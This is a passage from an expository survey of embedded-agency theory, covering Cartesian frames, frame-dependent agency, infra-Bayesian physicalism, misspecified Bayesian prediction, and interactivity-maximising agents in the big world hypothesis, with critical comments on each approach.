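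### Dividing one world in several ways

Scott Garrabrant's approach keeps the boundary but makes it a matter of choice. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start with a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world a · e to every pair of options. When the sets are finite, the frame is a table. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, gives this one:

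| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where the fact is false. It controls the fact if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, but not the weather.

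Observation is also defined in terms of rows. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first option where the fact is true and the second where it is false. The agent in the table cannot observe rain, because no row means "take the umbrella only if it rains". Adding that row and its opposite, "take the umbrella only if it is sunny", gives an agent that can. AIXI's definition takes inputs and outputs as given, whereas here they follow from the table.

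The same four worlds also fit into a table with one row and four columns. This table describes a bystander with only one option, so the environment settles both the umbrella and the weather. The bystander controls nothing, but by the definition it observes everything, because its single option trivially carries out every conditional plan. A table with four rows and one column describes an agent that controls everything and observes only what is certain anyway. No agent can both control and observe the same fact, because it would then have an option that made the fact false whenever it was true.

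Grouping worlds together can change what an agent controls. If we record only whether the agent gets wet, the umbrella row becomes "dry, dry" and the other row becomes "wet, dry". The agent can ensure that it stays dry but not that it gets wet, so it no longer controls anything recorded in the table.

Frames also allow comparisons between agents. Suppose a driver can take the seaside road or the highway and then discovers a country road. Every old option has an exact counterpart in the new table, so the driver with three roads is at least as powerful as the driver with two. In general, the comparison from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) uses a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E such that

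a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

Garrabrant and colleagues use such maps to describe a company's departments as its subagents, and a person who has made a commitment as a subagent of that person before the commitment.

The table can include a world without the agent as an ordinary entry. Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row has the same world in that column. AIXI can represent its own end only as missing probability or as a reward of 0 forever.

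The theory has no probabilities and no account of learning or computation. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, it concerns what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. It also assumes that the agent chooses freely among its rows, so the five-and-ten problem cannot arise. The table already contains the world in which the agent takes the other bill, but someone has to fill in that cell, and the theory provides no way to work out that entry from the agent's program.

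### Whether something is an agent at all

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that four conditions for agency, including the boundary between agent and environment, each depend on a standard that the observer chooses. They take most of these conditions from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues.

- **An agent has a boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
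- **It is the source of its actions.** One method looks for agents in a causal model, but its answer depends on which variables the model includes.
- **It has a goal.** We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to roll downhill. A reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour whatever.
- **It adapts.** A fixed rule from inputs to outputs responds to its input, but the rule itself never changes.

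Whether AIXI meets the last condition, adaptation, depends on the standard used. It adapts if its actions only need to change with experience, but not if its policy must change, because its policy is fixed.

Abel and colleagues give no formal definition of a frame and no proof. With their examples, they make a good case that we need some standard before we can call a system an agent, but they also call the choice of standard arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Some standards may be more useful than others. Saying that a working thermostat aims at 20 degrees helps us predict what it will do when someone opens a window, but ascribing that goal to the broken one doesn't help, because we already know that it is stuck. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed as a test, as one possible principle for choosing a frame, but they leave the question open.

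### Finding the agent in a physical world

The laws of physics do not single out any observer. They describe something like a quantum state, while an agent receives something like the pixels of a camera. An AIXI hypothesis built on these laws therefore also needs a bridge rule, which picks out the agent's computer and translates physical states into percepts, and actions into physical events. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel set out what they see as the drawbacks of such rules.

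A bridge rule makes the true hypothesis longer, and Kosoy and Appel think that the rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. A prior that favours short programs is supposed to reflect the simplicity of the world, but the true hypothesis is not simple if it needs a bridge rule. The agent may also take strange exceptions to physical laws seriously. A towel over the camera turns every pixel black, which is easy to describe in terms of percepts. The hypothesis that physics changes once all the pixels are black therefore needs only a few extra bits, although nobody who thought in physical terms would believe it. Every hypothesis also assumes that the agent exists, so a theory such as evolution does not become more probable by explaining the agent's existence.

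A defender of AIXI can answer that a thousand extra bits of description add only about a thousand bits to a predictor's lifetime error. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners may be set back far more. If a reward lies behind a six-digit password, the password takes only 20 bits to write down, but an agent may need a million attempts to find it.

In their alternative, which has no bridge rule, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of a collection of programs. The agent may not know those outputs. An operation called the bridge transform then identifies which of the programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical facts determine the program's output. A pocket calculator multiplying two large numbers counts as running the multiplication because its display would be different if the product were different,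 whereas a rock's state would be the same whatever the product was.

An agent that knows its own source code can apply this test to itself. It exists wherever the world runs that code, and its real experiences are the histories on which the code runs. Its goals refer to computations rather than percepts, so it can care about things it never observes. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines a diamond.

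With ordinary probabilities, the transform would count practically every program as running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesian hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

The 2021 version covers only finite sets and a fixed finite lifetime, and it assumes the agent can trust its memory and computer. Kosoy and Appel admit that it puts odd constraints on what the agent can value, which appear to conflict with some human preferences. They had also not yet proved that a physicalist agent learns faster than an agent with bridge rules, although faster learning was one of their main reasons for wanting a physicalist agent.

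### When no hypothesis is true

An agent inside a world is smaller than that world. The world's laws may still fit in its memory, since a few lines are enough to define the Game of Life. But to predict with them, the agent would need to know the state of all the relevant cells and have enough memory and time to simulate them. The world also keeps changing while the agent computes. If the agent's computer needs 100 steps of the world to complete one step of its own, an anvil that lands after 80 steps of the world arrives before the computer has completed a single step.

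The hypotheses such an agent can use therefore do not include the true environment μ, so w(μ) = 0 and the grain-of-truth condition fails. Reflective oracles do not help, because they assume unlimited computation and this agent is too small.

A coin shows what can go wrong. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent has room for only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.6 or that it is 0.4, and starts with equal weights. After any number of tosses, the ratio of the two weights is

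w(0.6) / w(0.4) = 1.5^(heads − tails).

When heads are ahead by 12, the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of the first hypothesis, and when tails are ahead by 12, it is equally sure of the second. With probability 1, a fair coin produces both situations infinitely often, so the agent never settles on either hypothesis. The bound on its total squared error, ½ · ln(1/w(μ)), is now infinite.

The agent also makes worse decisions. Suppose it can pay 0.55 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss is heads, or 0.55 for one that pays 1 if it is tails. It buys heads tickets when it is sure the chance of heads is 0.6 and tails tickets when it is sure the chance is 0.4, and it loses 0.05 on average each time. An infra-Bayesian agent could hold the single hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. It judges each ticket by its worst case, an average loss of 0.15, so it buys neither.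 It avoids the loss because its set of distributions contains the true one, even though it can't tell which one is true.

### Agents that must keep learning

Another response is to stop looking for one lasting solution. Under the big world hypothesis, the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent should keep adapting to the part it currently faces. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) formalises this idea so that the agent's limits come from its place in the world rather than from a separate rule.

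Lewandowski and colleagues describe a world that can run any program and in which each cell's next value depends only on nearby cells, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite group of cells. Some hold its input x, some its output y and the rest its internal state θ. In each cycle, one function computes y from x and θ, and another computes the next θ. They prove that if everything that affects the internal cells from outside passes through the input cells, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process. The usual cycle of actions and percepts is thus a special case, but with an agent that the world itself computes. An agent with 20 two-valued internal cells has about a million internal states, so with a constant input it must start to repeat itself within about a million cycles.

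Lewandowski and colleagues propose that the agent maximise a quantity they call interactivity. Let "future" stand for its next T inputs and outputs and "past" for all the earlier ones. Then

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past),

where K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that prints the future when it receives the past as input. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because both terms are small. An agent that tosses coins also scores close to zero, because both terms are large. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but that the past makes predictable.

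Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, and call this a speculative thesis. An agent that records 1,000 coin tosses and then plays them back is a counterexample, because it scores about 1,000 on interactivity although it has only copied the tosses.

They also state a theorem that the highest achievable interactivity rises with the agent's capacity and cannot exceed it by more than a constant. The proof of the upper limit treats all behaviour as generated by the agent, but behaviour is defined to include inputs. If the world repeatedly sends the same 1,000 random bits to a tiny agent, the inputs alone give an interactivity of about 1,000. The argument is more convincing for an agent that produces all of its own experience.

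### An agent that predicts itself

The experiments test an agent of this kind. It has no surroundings and observes only its own last action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers. Since no program can compute K, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. A linear predictor learns to forecast a discounted sum of the agent's future actions, and the policy, a neural network, chooses the actions. Each cycle has four steps.

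1. The policy generates a trial sequence of 10 actions.
2. One copy of the predictor stays frozen during the sequence, while another learns as it goes. The frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's is the estimate of interactivity.
3. The policy changes slightly to increase this difference.
4. The agent takes one real action, and the real predictor learns from it.

A good policy is therefore hard to predict with a fixed predictor but easy to predict with one that keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks with networks that use ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear policy sustained its interactivity, while the ReLU policy's score collapsed. The linear policy's actions formed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear rule could predict only for a short stretch. The ReLU policy's actions showed no predictable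 pattern. Making the linear network wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped much more.

The difference may come more from training than from a general property of nonlinear networks. The networks had at most four layers, but the calculation that adjusts the policy runs through all 10 trial actions, which makes it as deep as a 40-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that instability in this calculation could explain part of the difference. The predictor was also linear in every experiment, which may have favoured linear policies.

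Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning cannot maximise this version of interactivity. For the predictor, this is true by construction, because once it stops learning, its frozen and learning copies make the same errors and the score is zero. An agent with an ordinary goal, however, might do best to stop learning. A thermostat never learns, and if its fixed rule already keeps a house at the right temperature, learning could not improve it.
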